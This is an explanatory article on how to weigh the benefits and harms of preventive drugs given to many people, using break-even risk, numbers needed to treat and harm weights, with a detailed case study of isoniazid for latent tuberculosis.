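# Weighing benefit and harm when a toxic drug is given to many people and few would have fallen seriously ill

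## How the benefits and harms of treating many people are counted

People take preventive treatment to avoid an illness or complication they do not have. Examples include blood thinners against stroke, statins against heart attack, most vaccines, and drugs taken early in an infection to keep it from becoming severe. Most recipients would never have had the bad outcome, even without treatment. Doctors cannot tell beforehand who would, so they treat the whole group, and everyone in it risks side effects. The main drawback is the expense if the drug is harmless, but a toxic drug seriously harms a few people who would have stayed well, such as by causing liver failure or bleeding in the brain.

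Deciding whether to give such a drug starts with counting the bad outcomes it prevents and the injuries it causes. The number of injuries depends mostly on how many people take the drug, but the number of bad outcomes prevented depends on how many would have occurred without it, which varies greatly between populations and from year to year. A drug that is equally effective and equally toxic everywhere can therefore be well worth giving in one place and do more harm than good in another.

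### The terms and the formula

Baseline risk, also called the base rate, is the share of a group who would suffer the bad outcome over a stated period if untreated, for example 2% in five years. The relative risk reduction is the fraction of those bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. It is best estimated from a randomised trial, which assigns people or communities to treatment or comparison at random, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. The trial's estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

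The absolute risk reduction is the baseline risk multiplied by the relative risk reduction. It is the share of treated people who avoid the outcome because of the treatment. One divided by the absolute risk reduction is the number needed to treat, which is how many people doctors have to treat to prevent one bad outcome. The number needed to harm is how many people receive the treatment for each serious injury it causes.

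These two numbers are not yet comparable, because a stroke and a stomach bleed are different misfortunes. The harm weight puts them on one scale. It expresses how bad people judge the side-effect to be compared with the outcome the treatment prevents. A weight of 1 makes them equally bad, a weight of 0.5 makes the side-effect half as bad, and a fatal side-effect of a drug against non-fatal strokes would get a weight well above 1. Then:

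net benefit = baseline risk × relative risk reduction − harm rate × harm weight

The break-even risk is the baseline risk at which the two halves of this formula cancel out:

break-even risk = harm rate × harm weight ÷ relative risk reduction

Above the break-even risk the treatment does more good than harm on average, and below it more harm than good.

Doctors and regulators often speak of a "benefit:risk ratio" instead. Andrew Herxheimer of the UK Cochrane Centre, in an article for the Australian body NPS, objected that the term is confusing because a benefit is a good thing and a risk is a probability. He wanted people to compare benefit with harm, and the probability of benefit with the probability of harm. He also wanted them to consider size, timing and duration. A woman on the contraceptive pill gets the benefit tomorrow, for example, while a blood clot or heart attack, if she has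 one, may be 15 to 25 years away. The formula includes the probabilities, but the harm weight alone has to account for size, timing and duration.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people take a drug that halves their risk of a serious disease, a relative risk reduction of 50%. The drug seriously injures 0.3% of them, and the injury is about as bad as the disease, so the harm weight is 1.

At a baseline risk of 2%, 200 of the 10,000 would fall ill without the drug. The drug prevents 100 of these cases and injures 30 people, a trade-off most people would accept. The number needed to treat is 100 and the number needed to harm is 333.

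The baseline risk could fall to 0.4% if, for example, the disease became milder or doctors started prescribing the drug to younger patients. Only 40 people would then fall ill without the drug, so it would prevent 20 cases. It would still injure 30 people, so it would do more harm than good even though the drug itself had not changed.

The break-even risk lies between the two, at 0.3% ÷ 50% = 0.6%. At that risk, the drug prevents 30 cases and injures 30 people. If the injury is half as bad as the disease, the break-even risk drops to 0.3%, and the benefit now exceeds the harm in the population at 0.4%, where the drug prevents 20 cases and causes 30 injuries that count as 15.

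| Baseline risk | Cases without the drug, per 10,000 | Cases prevented | People injured | Net, harm weight 1 | Net, harm weight 0.5 | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 30 | +70 | +85 | 100 |
| 0.6% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | +15 | 333 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 20 | 30 | −10 | +5 | 500 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 15 | 30 | −15 | 0 | 667 |

If the side-effect is equally likely in people who would have fallen ill and people who would not, then even in the top row about 29 of the 30 injured people would have stayed well without the drug and so gained nothing from it.

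The rates of benefit and harm must cover the same period. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* (2006) contains a similar hypothetical case, in which a treatment halves the five-year risk of disease but causes serious complications in 3 per 1,000 people every year. Over five years the harm adds up to 1.5%, so the break-even risk is 3%. Comparing the yearly harm with the five-year benefit would put it at 0.6%, and many people with risks between 0.6% and 3% would be treated even though their expected harm exceeds their expected benefit.

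### Treating only the people at high risk

Individual risks can vary widely around an average baseline risk of 0.4%. Doctors can often use a risk factor, a score or a test to sort people and treat only those selected, which is called targeting.

Suppose a score is used to select one fifth of the people in the 0.4% population, and 60% of the cases would occur in this fifth without treatment. These 2,000 people would have 24 of the 40 expected cases, a baseline risk of 1.2%, which is twice the break-even risk. Treating only them would prevent 12 cases and injure 6 people. The other 8,000 have a baseline risk of 0.2%, and treating them too would prevent another 8 cases and injure another 24 people.

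Targeting therefore turns a net loss of 10 into a net gain of 6, but eight people fall ill who would have avoided the illness if everyone had taken the drug. These eight are easier to see because they are patients whom the programme left out, whereas the 24 people who avoided an injury will never know it.

Targeting helps only when the people it leaves out are below the break-even risk. In the population with an average risk of 2%, the top fifth by the same score has a risk of 6% and the rest a risk of 1%, both above the break-even risk of 0.6%. Leaving out the 8,000 would mean 40 more cases of disease in order to avoid 24 injuries, so doctors should treat everybody. Targeting also depends on how well the score identifies people at high risk. If, at 0.4% average risk, the chosen fifth included only a quarter of the cases, its baseline risk would be 0.5%, and the drug would not be worth giving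 even to them.

Trial results usually come as one average, which hides how much the benefit varies between participants. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (2010) describes a hypothetical trial in which the treatment cuts everyone's risk by 25% and the overall number needed to treat is 50. The number is 20 for high-risk participants and 100 for the typical participant, so the overall figure is wrong by a factor of two or more for nearly everyone in the trial.

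Real trials show the same thing. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that had used prediction models to re-examine a total of 162 randomised trials. In 24 of the reports, the reviewers judged the differences between patients both credible and large enough to change the choice of treatment. Nineteen of the 24 concerned treatments that had done better in the trial as a whole, yet between 5% and 67% of the participants belonged to subgroups that could expect no benefit, or possibly net harm. The 67% comes from a trial of apixaban, a blood thinner, in cancer patients living at home. The drug roughly halved the rate of blood clots overall, but participants whose baseline risk of a clot was below 8% got no benefit from it and bled more. A strongly positive trial can therefore include a majority who should not have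 the drug. The figure of 24 out of 65 is a poor guide to how common the problem is in trials generally, because the review included only reports that cited a 2020 guideline on this kind of analysis, and researchers who undertake such an analysis presumably suspect that they will find something.

### Where the method comes from

Building on a proposal by Lubsen and Tijssen, Glasziou and Irwig (1995), in *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment*, considered a treatment's benefit and harm separately. Benefit rises in proportion to the patient's baseline risk, while harm stays roughly fixed, so below some low level of risk the harm outweighs the benefit and the patient should not be treated. Doctors used to judge whether a trial's result applied to a patient by asking whether that patient could have entered the trial. Glasziou and Irwig argued that this was the wrong question,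 because some excluded patients would gain from the treatment and some eligible patients would not.

They explained the rising line with a small calculation. If 12% of untreated patients and 9% of treated patients die, the absolute reduction is 3 percentage points and the relative reduction is 25%. Treatment cannot also lower a baseline risk of 2% by 3 points, because the death rate would then be minus 1%. It is more reasonable to apply the 25% relative reduction, which lowers the risk from 2% to 1.5%.

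Applying the model takes four steps. First, doctors take the relative risk reduction from randomised trials, preferably several pooled together. Second, they check that this reduction is constant across risk groups and that the harm is fixed, because relative effects sometimes differ between groups and the harm from some drugs rises with the risk of disease. Third, they put benefit and harm on one scale. Finally, they estimate the individual patient's baseline risk, ideally from studies that followed large numbers of ordinary patients over time.

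Glasziou and Irwig's own example was warfarin, a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In trials it reduced the relative risk of stroke by about 73%. The danger was bleeding inside the skull, and every warfarin patient in the trials who had such a bleed died. To compare a stroke with a death, they used surveys of quality of life, in which life after a stroke scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (good health). A stroke therefore counts as about a quarter as bad as a death, which makes the harm weight about 4. The break-even risk of stroke came out between 2% and 3% a year. According to the formula, that implies roughly one fatal bleed per 200 patients a year.

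In one of the trials, 42% of the participants had none of three warning signs (high blood pressure, recent heart failure, an earlier clot), and for them benefit and harm were about equal. When heart scans were added to the assessment, 26% of the participants still had no risk factors, and for them the benefit clearly did not outweigh the harm. All of these people had been eligible for a trial with a strongly positive result.

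Two decades earlier, in 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer had approached the problem from the side of diagnosis. Their doctor does not know whether the patient has a disease, has no further test to order, and must decide whether to treat. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, B is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease: how much better the outcome is with treatment than without. H is the net harm to a patient who does not have it: how much worse the outcome is with treatment than without. If p is the probability of disease, treating brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. The two balance when p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

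Pt = 1 / (1 + B/H)

The probability of disease above which the doctor should treat depends only on the ratio of B, the benefit to the sick, to H, the harm to the healthy. That probability is 10% when B is 9 times H, and 1% when B is 99 times H.

The break-even risk is the same threshold if "has the disease" is read as "would suffer the outcome if untreated" and everything is measured in units of that outcome. In the worked example, someone who was never going to fall ill can only be harmed by the drug, so H is the harm rate times the harm weight, 0.003. Someone who was going to fall ill has a 50% chance of avoiding illness with the drug but runs the same risk of injury, so B is 0.5 − 0.003 = 0.497. B/H is then about 166, and Pt is 0.6%, as before. In general, the harm term cancels out of the denominator, so the threshold is harm rate × harm weight ÷ relative risk reduction.

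It is possible to get this translation badly wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues use a trial of rivaroxaban, another blood thinner, in people who had already had one clot and been treated for it. Over a further 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of those on placebo had another clot and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. Against this stood 4.8% with extra bleeding. Putting these figures into a version of the diagnostic formula produces a threshold of 83%, which no doctor would follow. The mistake is that every patient in the trial already had the condition, so there was no diagnosis left to be uncertain about. The useful question is how high the risk of another clot must be, and the answer is 4.8% ÷ 81%, or 5.9%. (Djulbegovic and colleagues label the 4.8% "major bleeding", but it probably includes lesser bleeds. Counting only the major ones would put the threshold a good deal lower.)

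*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) later covered cases where a test is available, replacing the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test and act on the result between them. This bears on targeting because tests can be wrong and are sometimes dangerous, and a test is worth doing only where its result could change the decision.

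### How far the weights can move the answer

Trials can measure the relative risk reduction and sometimes the harm rate. The harm weight has to come from people's values, which differ widely. Patients in the studies that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite rated a bleed on average about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the rivaroxaban threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. But some patients would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%, even though the medical facts are the same.

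A more elaborate calculation has the same difficulty. Yebyo, Günthard and colleagues (2025), in *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV*, weighed heart attacks, strokes and related events against diabetes, muscle damage and several other harms, weighting each harm separately. The benefits of statins outweighed the harms for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 13.8%. This threshold ranged from 5% to more than 30% when the researchers varied the weights on the harms, and from 11.6% to 54% when they varied the weight on cardiovascular disease. The weights came from people without HIV in Ethiopia and Switzerland, because none had been collected from people with HIV. The estimates of benefit and harm are also less reliable than a trial's, because the researchers compared patients who had started statins with similar patients who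 had not.

Stating a break-even risk to a decimal place therefore implies more precision than anyone has. This often doesn't matter. If a population's baseline risk is ten times the break-even risk, the benefits of treatment outweigh the harms under any reasonable weights. When the two risks are close, the conclusion depends on whose weights are used, and there is a good case for letting individual patients use their own.

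### Why "halves the risk" is not enough

The drug in the worked example halves the risk of disease whether the baseline risk is 2% or 0.4%. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise this in both populations, although the drug does more harm than good in one of them.

Cook (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, gave the example of drugs for high blood pressure. Among people with moderately raised pressure, about 20% would have a stroke within five years, and treatment reduced this to 12%. Among people with mildly raised pressure, the baseline risk was only 1.5%. The relative reduction was 40% in both groups, but the number needed to treat was 13 in the moderate group and 167 in the mild group, so the relative reduction alone could mislead doctors about how vigorously to treat each group. Cook also described a quick way to estimate the number for an individual patient, which is to divide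 the trial's number by the ratio of the patient's baseline risk to the risk in the trial. A patient at half the risk has twice the number needed to treat, provided the relative reduction holds.

The choice of figure sways professionals as well as the public. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* (2013) describes a survey in which researchers asked general practitioners whether they would take a drug that cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, and 68% said yes. Researchers told another group that the drug would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, and 18% said yes. Both wordings describe the same effect. The 68% may have understood the matter as well as the 18% did, because a drug that prevents one death for every 100 people who take it is a good drug unless its harms are considerable. Both wordings leave out the harms,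 so the practitioners did not have enough information to decide.

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review of 35 studies, found the same tendency in milder form. Both patients and health professionals thought a benefit was larger, and were more willing to accept the treatment, when they saw the relative figure instead of the absolute one. The studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The reviewers' argument against giving relative figures alone holds however people respond to them, because a relative benefit cannot be compared with an absolute harm. Readers are likely to make that comparison if a leaflet puts a 50% lower risk of disease next to a 0.3% chance of side effects.

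Relative figures can also exaggerate harm. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, recounts how the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned in 1995 that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. The risk rose from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year.

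### Harms too rare for a trial to show

The harm rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. Herxheimer pointed out that researchers design trials to measure an expected benefit, whereas most harms are unexpected and are noted only incidentally. Trials also tend to exclude the people the drug is most likely to injure. Glasziou and Irwig mention that trials of clot-dissolving drugs often excluded patients with a history of stomach ulcers, who might bleed. The harm rate may therefore be higher among the general public than in the trial.

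Even a perfectly observed trial can be too small to reveal a rare harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand had described in 1983. If none of n patients has suffered a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If each patient has a risk r, the chance that all n escape the harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for r gives the largest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. For small risks this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest rate of these outcomes compatible with the results ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

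In the worked example, the drug injures 0.3% of those who take it. If a trial gives it to 300 people, there is a 41% chance that none will be injured. With 1,000 people, that chance is still 5%. To show that a harm affects at most 1 in 10,000 people, researchers would need to treat 30,000 without a single case. These figures assume that the injury hardly ever happens without the drug. If it is also common among untreated people, as heart attacks are, researchers need far larger trials to show that the drug causes a few more.

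Regulators approve drugs on much less evidence. INHN's *Regulatory requirements for investigational treatment exposure in development programs* quotes the 1995 American guidance on drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions, which recommends exposing about 1,500 people in all, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure*, the European version of the guideline, is still in force. By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 people is harmed, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 injuries among a million users. For a harm that takes a year to develop, the rate could be as high as 3% even if none of 100 people exposed for a year is harmed.

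Readers of a report of "no serious adverse effects" should therefore ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) notes that the rule also applies within subgroups. A trial of 3,000 treated people that includes 150 over 80 can exclude a harm rate above 0.1% overall, but only a rate above 2% among those over 80.

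The figure of 3/n is an upper limit on the harm rate and a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as the harm rate out of caution can lead to worse decisions. The paper recommends starting from what is already known, such as the record of similar drugs, and carrying the whole range of plausible rates through the calculation. If 300 people have taken the drug in the worked example without injury, the upper limit is 1%. At equal weights, this gives a break-even risk of 2%, so a cautious doctor would withhold the drug from people with a baseline risk of 1.5%. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, withholding the drug from 10,000 of these people prevents one injury and allows 75 cases of the disease.

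## Isoniazid for people with latent tuberculosis

Doctors have used the antibiotic isoniazid against tuberculosis for about 70 years. It also prevents the disease in people who carry the bacterium but feel well. In a few people, it destroys the liver. Trials with more than 100,000 participants had not alerted doctors to this danger, and American doctors believed the drug was almost harmless when they began giving it to large numbers of carriers in the 1960s.

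### Why most carriers never fall ill

Most people who breathe in tuberculosis bacteria keep the infection under control. In this state, called latent infection, a small number of bacteria survive, but the person has no symptoms and cannot infect anyone. About two billion people, a quarter of the world's population, have latent infection, according to *WHO's recommendations on TB preventive therapy* (Sterling, 2026). The share ranges from about 5% in the United States to about half in Kampala, Uganda.

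*Detección de la infección tuberculosa y tratamiento preventivo* (Castro, 2026) reports that only 5% to 10% of carriers with healthy immune systems ever develop tuberculosis, and that half of those who do fall ill within a year of infection. At least nine in ten of these carriers would therefore stay well without treatment. The case for treating them anyway is that tuberculosis is contagious and killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. *Treatment for Latent Tuberculosis Infection*, the current guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, attributes about 80% of US cases to untreated latent infections.

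A carrier's risk of falling ill depends heavily on how long ago they were infected. *Optimizing Latent Tuberculosis Treatment Strategies Among Immigrants From High-Burden Settings* (Tabackman, Karoly and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that 38 of every 1,000 carriers fall ill in the first year. The yearly figure drops to 3.4 per 1,000 around the fifth year, 0.76 around the tenth and 0.38 around the twenty-fifth. Two people with the same positive test can therefore differ a hundredfold in their risk for the coming year.

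### From mass treatment to targeted testing

The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, first recommended isoniazid for latent infection in 1965. The advice covered people with signs of old, untreated tuberculosis and people whose skin test had recently turned positive. In 1967 the society and the US Public Health Service extended it to everyone with a skin reaction of at least 10 millimetres. About 7% of Americans tested positive in 1973, according to *Isoniazid prophylaxis of tuberculosis* (1979), which is roughly 15 million people. CDC's *Targeted Tuberculin Testing and Treatment of Latent Tuberculosis Infection* (2000) quotes the 1967 statement as saying that the drug had "virtually no side effects". The society and the Public Health Service hoped to cut future tuberculosis in high-risk groups by 50% to 75%.

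They had some grounds for this. In the Public Health Service's trials among contacts of tuberculosis patients, about as many people on the placebo as on isoniazid stopped treatment because of suspected side effects. A few people developed hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, but researchers did not suspect the drug because hepatitis has many other causes.

In 1970, after an outbreak of tuberculosis on Capitol Hill in Washington, several thousand people started taking isoniazid. Nineteen of them developed signs of liver disease, and two died of liver failure. The Public Health Service then monitored nearly 14,000 people who took the drug in 1971 and 1972. About 1% developed hepatitis that was probably due to isoniazid. No one under 20 developed it, compared with 2.3% of people over 50. Daily drinkers had four times the rate of people who did not drink.

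Eight people in the survey died of hepatitis, seven of them in Baltimore. Years later, a review of death certificates found that deaths from cirrhosis had risen sharply in and around Baltimore in 1972, so something else may have been damaging livers there, though nobody has established what. The eight deaths strongly influenced later calculations, so the accuracy of those calculations depends heavily on whether the Baltimore cluster was typical.

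In 1974 new guidelines advised against treating people over 35 who were at low risk of active tuberculosis. Unlike most targeting, which selects people by how much they stand to gain, the age limit was based on how likely the drug was to injure them. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, because the risk of hepatitis rises gradually with age. It also led to a long dispute, which CDC blames for a fall in the use of isoniazid even among people at high risk of tuberculosis, who clearly needed it.

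The 2000 guideline dropped the age limit on treatment for people at high risk, meaning those who were infected recently or whose health makes tuberculosis more likely. It recommended that clinics test these people and treat any who were infected. One of its headings states that a decision to test is a decision to treat. The guideline advised doctors to stop routinely testing everybody else, including groups such as teachers and food handlers.

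### The trial of three, six and twelve months

The best evidence on how long to take isoniazid comes from a trial by the International Union Against Tuberculosis. Participants had lung scars from old tuberculosis, which put them at higher risk than most carriers. They took either a placebo or isoniazid for 3, 6 or 12 months, and the researchers counted new cases over five years.

| Treatment | Tuberculosis within five years | Cases prevented per 10,000 | Number needed to treat |
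|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.43% | – | – |
| 3 months | 1.13% | 30 | 333 |
| 6 months | 0.50% | 93 | 108 |
| 12 months | 0.36% | 107 | 93 |

*Clinical perspectives of isoniazid-induced liver injury* (Lei, Gu and Ma, 2021) reports that 0.5% of people on isoniazid in the same trial had hepatitis, compared with 0.1% of those on placebo. That is 40 extra cases per 10,000 people, a number needed to harm of 250. Twelve months of treatment therefore prevented two to three cases of tuberculosis for each case of hepatitis it caused.

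The balance looks much worse with the hepatitis rates from the American survey. At the overall rate of 1%, the drug would cause 100 cases of hepatitis per 10,000 people while preventing 107 cases of tuberculosis. At the rate for people over 50, it would cause 230 cases of hepatitis. This comparison somewhat understates the case for isoniazid, because the protection lasts longer than five years and most of the hepatitis is mild. But these participants had an above-average risk of tuberculosis, so the drug would prevent fewer cases among typical carriers of the same age.

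Later studies also found that the risk of liver damage increases with age, but their estimates of the risk differ. In Memphis, 0.44% of patients under 35 and 2.08% of those over 49 had blood levels of liver enzymes more than five times the normal limit. In Seattle, only 0.28% of patients over 65 had raised enzymes together with symptoms. The two clinics defined liver damage differently, which probably explains much of the gap. The choice of definition can affect a calculation of benefit and harm as much as the patient's age does.

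The length of treatment also matters, because most of the harm occurs before most of the benefit. Lei and colleagues report that about 60% of the hepatitis in the American survey began within three months and 80% within six. A three-month course would therefore carry more than half the hepatitis risk of a full year, but in the international trial it had only 28% of the benefit. Continuing to six months tripled the number of tuberculosis cases prevented, while another six months prevented only 14 more per 10,000.

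This makes stopping treatment halfway a poor choice, but many patients do it. When CDC wrote its 2000 guideline, only 60% of Americans who started treatment completed six months. Among participants in the international trial who took nearly all their pills, a year of isoniazid prevented 93% of tuberculosis cases, compared with 75% among everyone assigned to it. The guideline made nine months the preferred length because analyses of older trials suggested that further treatment added little. Six months remained acceptable, partly because an economic analysis found that it cost half as much per case prevented as either three or twelve months.

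### Recent infection and HIV

People whose skin test has just turned from negative to positive are called converters. The 1,472 converters in the placebo groups of two American trials developed tuberculosis at a rate of 12.9 cases per 1,000 person-years in the first year (a person-year is one person followed for one year), but 1.6 per 1,000 over the next seven years. Similarly, of 2,550 unvaccinated British schoolchildren who converted, 4.7% developed tuberculosis within 15 years, and 82% of these cases came within two years of infection.

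The danger from HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, does not fade in this way. The virus weakens the immune defences that control the bacteria, so a tuberculosis infection from decades ago can become active. In an American study of people with HIV and a positive skin test, 45 per 1,000 developed tuberculosis each year. Rates in other studies ranged from 35 to 162. All these figures date from before 2000, and HIV treatment has since improved.

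One way to compare these groups is by how long it takes for the tuberculosis prevented to make up for the hepatitis caused. Suppose isoniazid prevents 75% of tuberculosis cases, gives 1% of people hepatitis, and a case of hepatitis is as bad as a case of tuberculosis. The benefit then equals the harm when a group's cumulative risk of tuberculosis without treatment reaches about 1.3%.

| Group | Tuberculosis cases per 1,000 people a year, untreated | Time to reach a risk of 1.3% |
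|---|---|---|
| HIV and a positive skin test | 45 | 4 months |
| Converters, first year | 12.9 | 1 year |
| Converters, later years | 1.6 | 8 years |
| Infected about 25 years ago | 0.38 | 35 years |

Converters need treatment promptly, because most of their risk falls within the first two years. For people with HIV, treatment is worthwhile even if the infection is old. The last row favors isoniazid, since it assumes that the risk stops falling after 25 years. A 60-year-old in that group would probably die of something else before the benefit equaled the harm.

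The skin test also helps to select which patients with HIV to treat. According to WHO's *TB preventive treatment options*, isoniazid lowered the risk of tuberculosis by 64% in people with HIV who tested positive, but by only 33% in people with HIV overall. (With 64% instead of 75%, the time in the first row is still about four months.) Trials found no significant benefit in people with HIV who tested negative. However, a negative result is less reassuring in people with HIV, because the virus can suppress the skin reaction.

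### The decision analyses

The main dispute concerned low-risk reactors, adults who react to the skin test but have no recent infection and no illness that raises their risk. A trial comparing deaths would have needed an enormous number of patients, so researchers built decision analyses instead. They assigned imaginary patients a probability of hepatitis, tuberculosis and death at each step, and calculated how long the patients would live on average with and without isoniazid.

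In 1981 a group led by William Taylor concluded that the risks of isoniazid outweighed the benefits even for young adults, for whom the guidelines still recommended treatment. Rose, Schechter and Silver (1986), in *The Age Threshold for Isoniazid Chemoprophylaxis*, concluded nearly the opposite. In their model, isoniazid lengthened life and prevented fatal illness at every age from 10 to 80, although the margin was small for the elderly.

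Two years later, Tsevat, Taylor and colleagues (1988), in *Isoniazid for the tuberculin reactor*, found that withholding the drug increased life expectancy by 4 to 17 days at every age from 20 to 80. One of them was Stephen Pauker, who had helped devise the treatment threshold. Adjusting for quality of life did not change the result. They thought the tiny size of the difference was more important than its direction, and suggested that patients decide for themselves whether a few days mattered.

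Shelley Salpeter and colleagues reversed the conclusion again in 1997. Their analysis, summarised in *Isoniazid Prophylaxis for TB* (Fein, 1998), assumed that doctors monitor patients for liver damage. On that assumption, isoniazid added about five days of life expectancy at ages 35 and 50, and three days at 70.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. When Rose and colleagues counted illnesses instead of deaths or years of life, the harm of isoniazid exceeded its benefit between the ages of 50 and 65. Counting illnesses gives a case of hepatitis the same weight as a case of tuberculosis. If hepatitis is less often fatal, the drug can cause more illnesses than it prevents and still save lives.

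The death rate from isoniazid hepatitis matters most. Salpeter's group put it at about 1 death per 100,000 people treated, and found that it would have to be 35 times higher before withholding the drug became the better choice. Published estimates differ by more than that. The 1971–72 survey recorded eight deaths among nearly 14,000 people, or about 57 per 100,000. Lei and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 per 100,000, based on reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Salpeter's break-even point of about 35 per 100,000 lies between these two older figures, so under the model isoniazid would be the better choice at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

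The survey's rate is probably too high for patients today. Most of the deaths were in one city during an unexplained rise in liver disease, and doctors now stop the drug sooner. A rate of 1 per 100,000 is harder to verify, because researchers would have to follow hundreds of thousands of patients. The rate also depends on who takes the drug. Fein mentions a study of elderly nursing-home residents in which 4.5% of those on isoniazid developed hepatitis, which is far above the average for all ages.

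*Cost-effectiveness of tuberculosis evaluation and treatment of newly-arrived immigrants* contains a similar test of its assumptions, in which hepatitis rates would have to be about 18 times higher than assumed before treating the lowest-risk immigrants did net harm. This is reassuring only if the assumed rates were roughly right.

An average gain of five days could mean, for example, that one patient in 730 lives ten years longer and the others gain nothing. With odds like these, a patient who drinks heavily or dislikes taking pills for months could reasonably refuse isoniazid, and one who dreads infecting a grandchild could reasonably accept it.

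These few days per person add up across a whole population. Salpeter, Sanders and Truwit (1998) estimated in *Prophylaxis with isoniazid for low-risk tuberculin reactors* that treating all low-risk reactors over 35 in the United States could save 35,000 lives and more than $2 billion. Another economic analysis, *Tuberculosis prevention*, found that treating low-risk reactors cost $12,625 per year of life gained, which is cheap by medical standards.

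But multiplying a small average by millions of people also multiplies any error in it. Per million people treated, Salpeter's five days come to about 13,700 years of life gained, while the smallest loss that Tsevat and colleagues found, four days, comes to 11,000 years lost. A health department that treats everyone because of the first estimate risks thousands of years of other people's lives by relying on a death rate that nobody knows well. Salpeter's group found a larger benefit when they included the people whom a patient with tuberculosis might infect, but those people do not run the risk of hepatitis.

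### Monitoring as a way to lower the harm

Since 1974, guidelines have recommended that clinics give patients no more than a month's supply of isoniazid at a time and ask them about hepatitis symptoms every month. The 1983 version added regular blood tests for people over 35 and others at higher risk. Many public clinics later relied mainly on symptoms. They taught patients to stop the drug at once and come in for an examination if they felt sick, lost their appetite or noticed dark urine.

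One such clinic treated more than 11,000 people over seven years. It recorded 11 cases of liver damage with symptoms, one of which needed hospital care, and no deaths. These results are compatible, by the rule of three, with a death rate of up to about 27 per 100,000, just below the 35 at which the conclusion from Salpeter's model would change. They therefore support treatment under good supervision, though they come from one clinic and do not show how the oldest patients fared.

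Stopping isoniazid soon after symptoms begin seems to save patients. In a study of eight people who needed a liver transplant because of the drug, seven had kept taking it for at least ten days after their symptoms began. CDC now generally advises doctors to withhold isoniazid if liver enzymes exceed three times the upper limit of normal in a patient with symptoms, or five times in a patient without. It recommends a blood test before treatment only for people with risks such as liver disease, regular drinking, HIV or pregnancy.

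Monitoring makes isoniazid safer, which changes who should take it. If monitoring lowered the rate of serious hepatitis from 1% to 0.1%, the break-even risk would fall from 1.3% to 0.13%, and many people at fairly low risk would then benefit. A clinic that cannot see its patients every month should use a higher threshold. Monitoring cannot prevent every death, because some patients have few symptoms until the damage is severe, as Lei and colleagues note.

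### False positives where infection is rare

All these calculations assume that a person with a positive skin test is infected. For the test, a clinician injects a little protein from the bacterium under the skin and measures the swelling two or three days later. The test detects nearly all infections in people with normal immune systems, but people who have been exposed to related bacteria, or have had the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, can also react to it.

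Suppose the test detects every infection and has a specificity of 99%, meaning that 1% of uninfected people test positive. If 1% of 10,000 people are infected, all 100 of them test positive, and so do 99 of the 9,900 uninfected people, so about half of the positive results are false. If only 0.1% are infected, there are 10 true positives and about 100 false ones, so about nine in ten positive results are false.

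| Share infected | True positives per 10,000 tested | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The CDC estimated in 2000 that 5% to 10% of Americans were infected with tuberculosis, but only 0.1% to 1% of children starting school in many areas. The test is equally accurate in both groups, but a positive result is more likely to be false in these children.

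People with false positives have no infection to treat but run the same risk of hepatitis as anyone else who takes isoniazid. When half of the positives are false, the average benefit per person treated is halved, and the break-even risk for people who are infected doubles. When nine in ten are false, the break-even risk rises about elevenfold. False positives are less dangerous for schoolchildren, who hardly ever get isoniazid hepatitis, than for low-risk adults such as the teachers who used to need a test for their jobs.

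The 2000 guideline dealt with this by requiring a larger reaction in people less likely to be infected. Five millimetres of swelling counts as positive in someone with HIV or recent close contact with a patient, 10 millimetres in other people at increased risk, and 15 millimetres in people at low risk. A higher cut-off produces fewer false positives but misses more infections. Curley, a doctor at MetroHealth Medical Center, explains that the value of a positive result was falling because infection was becoming rarer in the general population.

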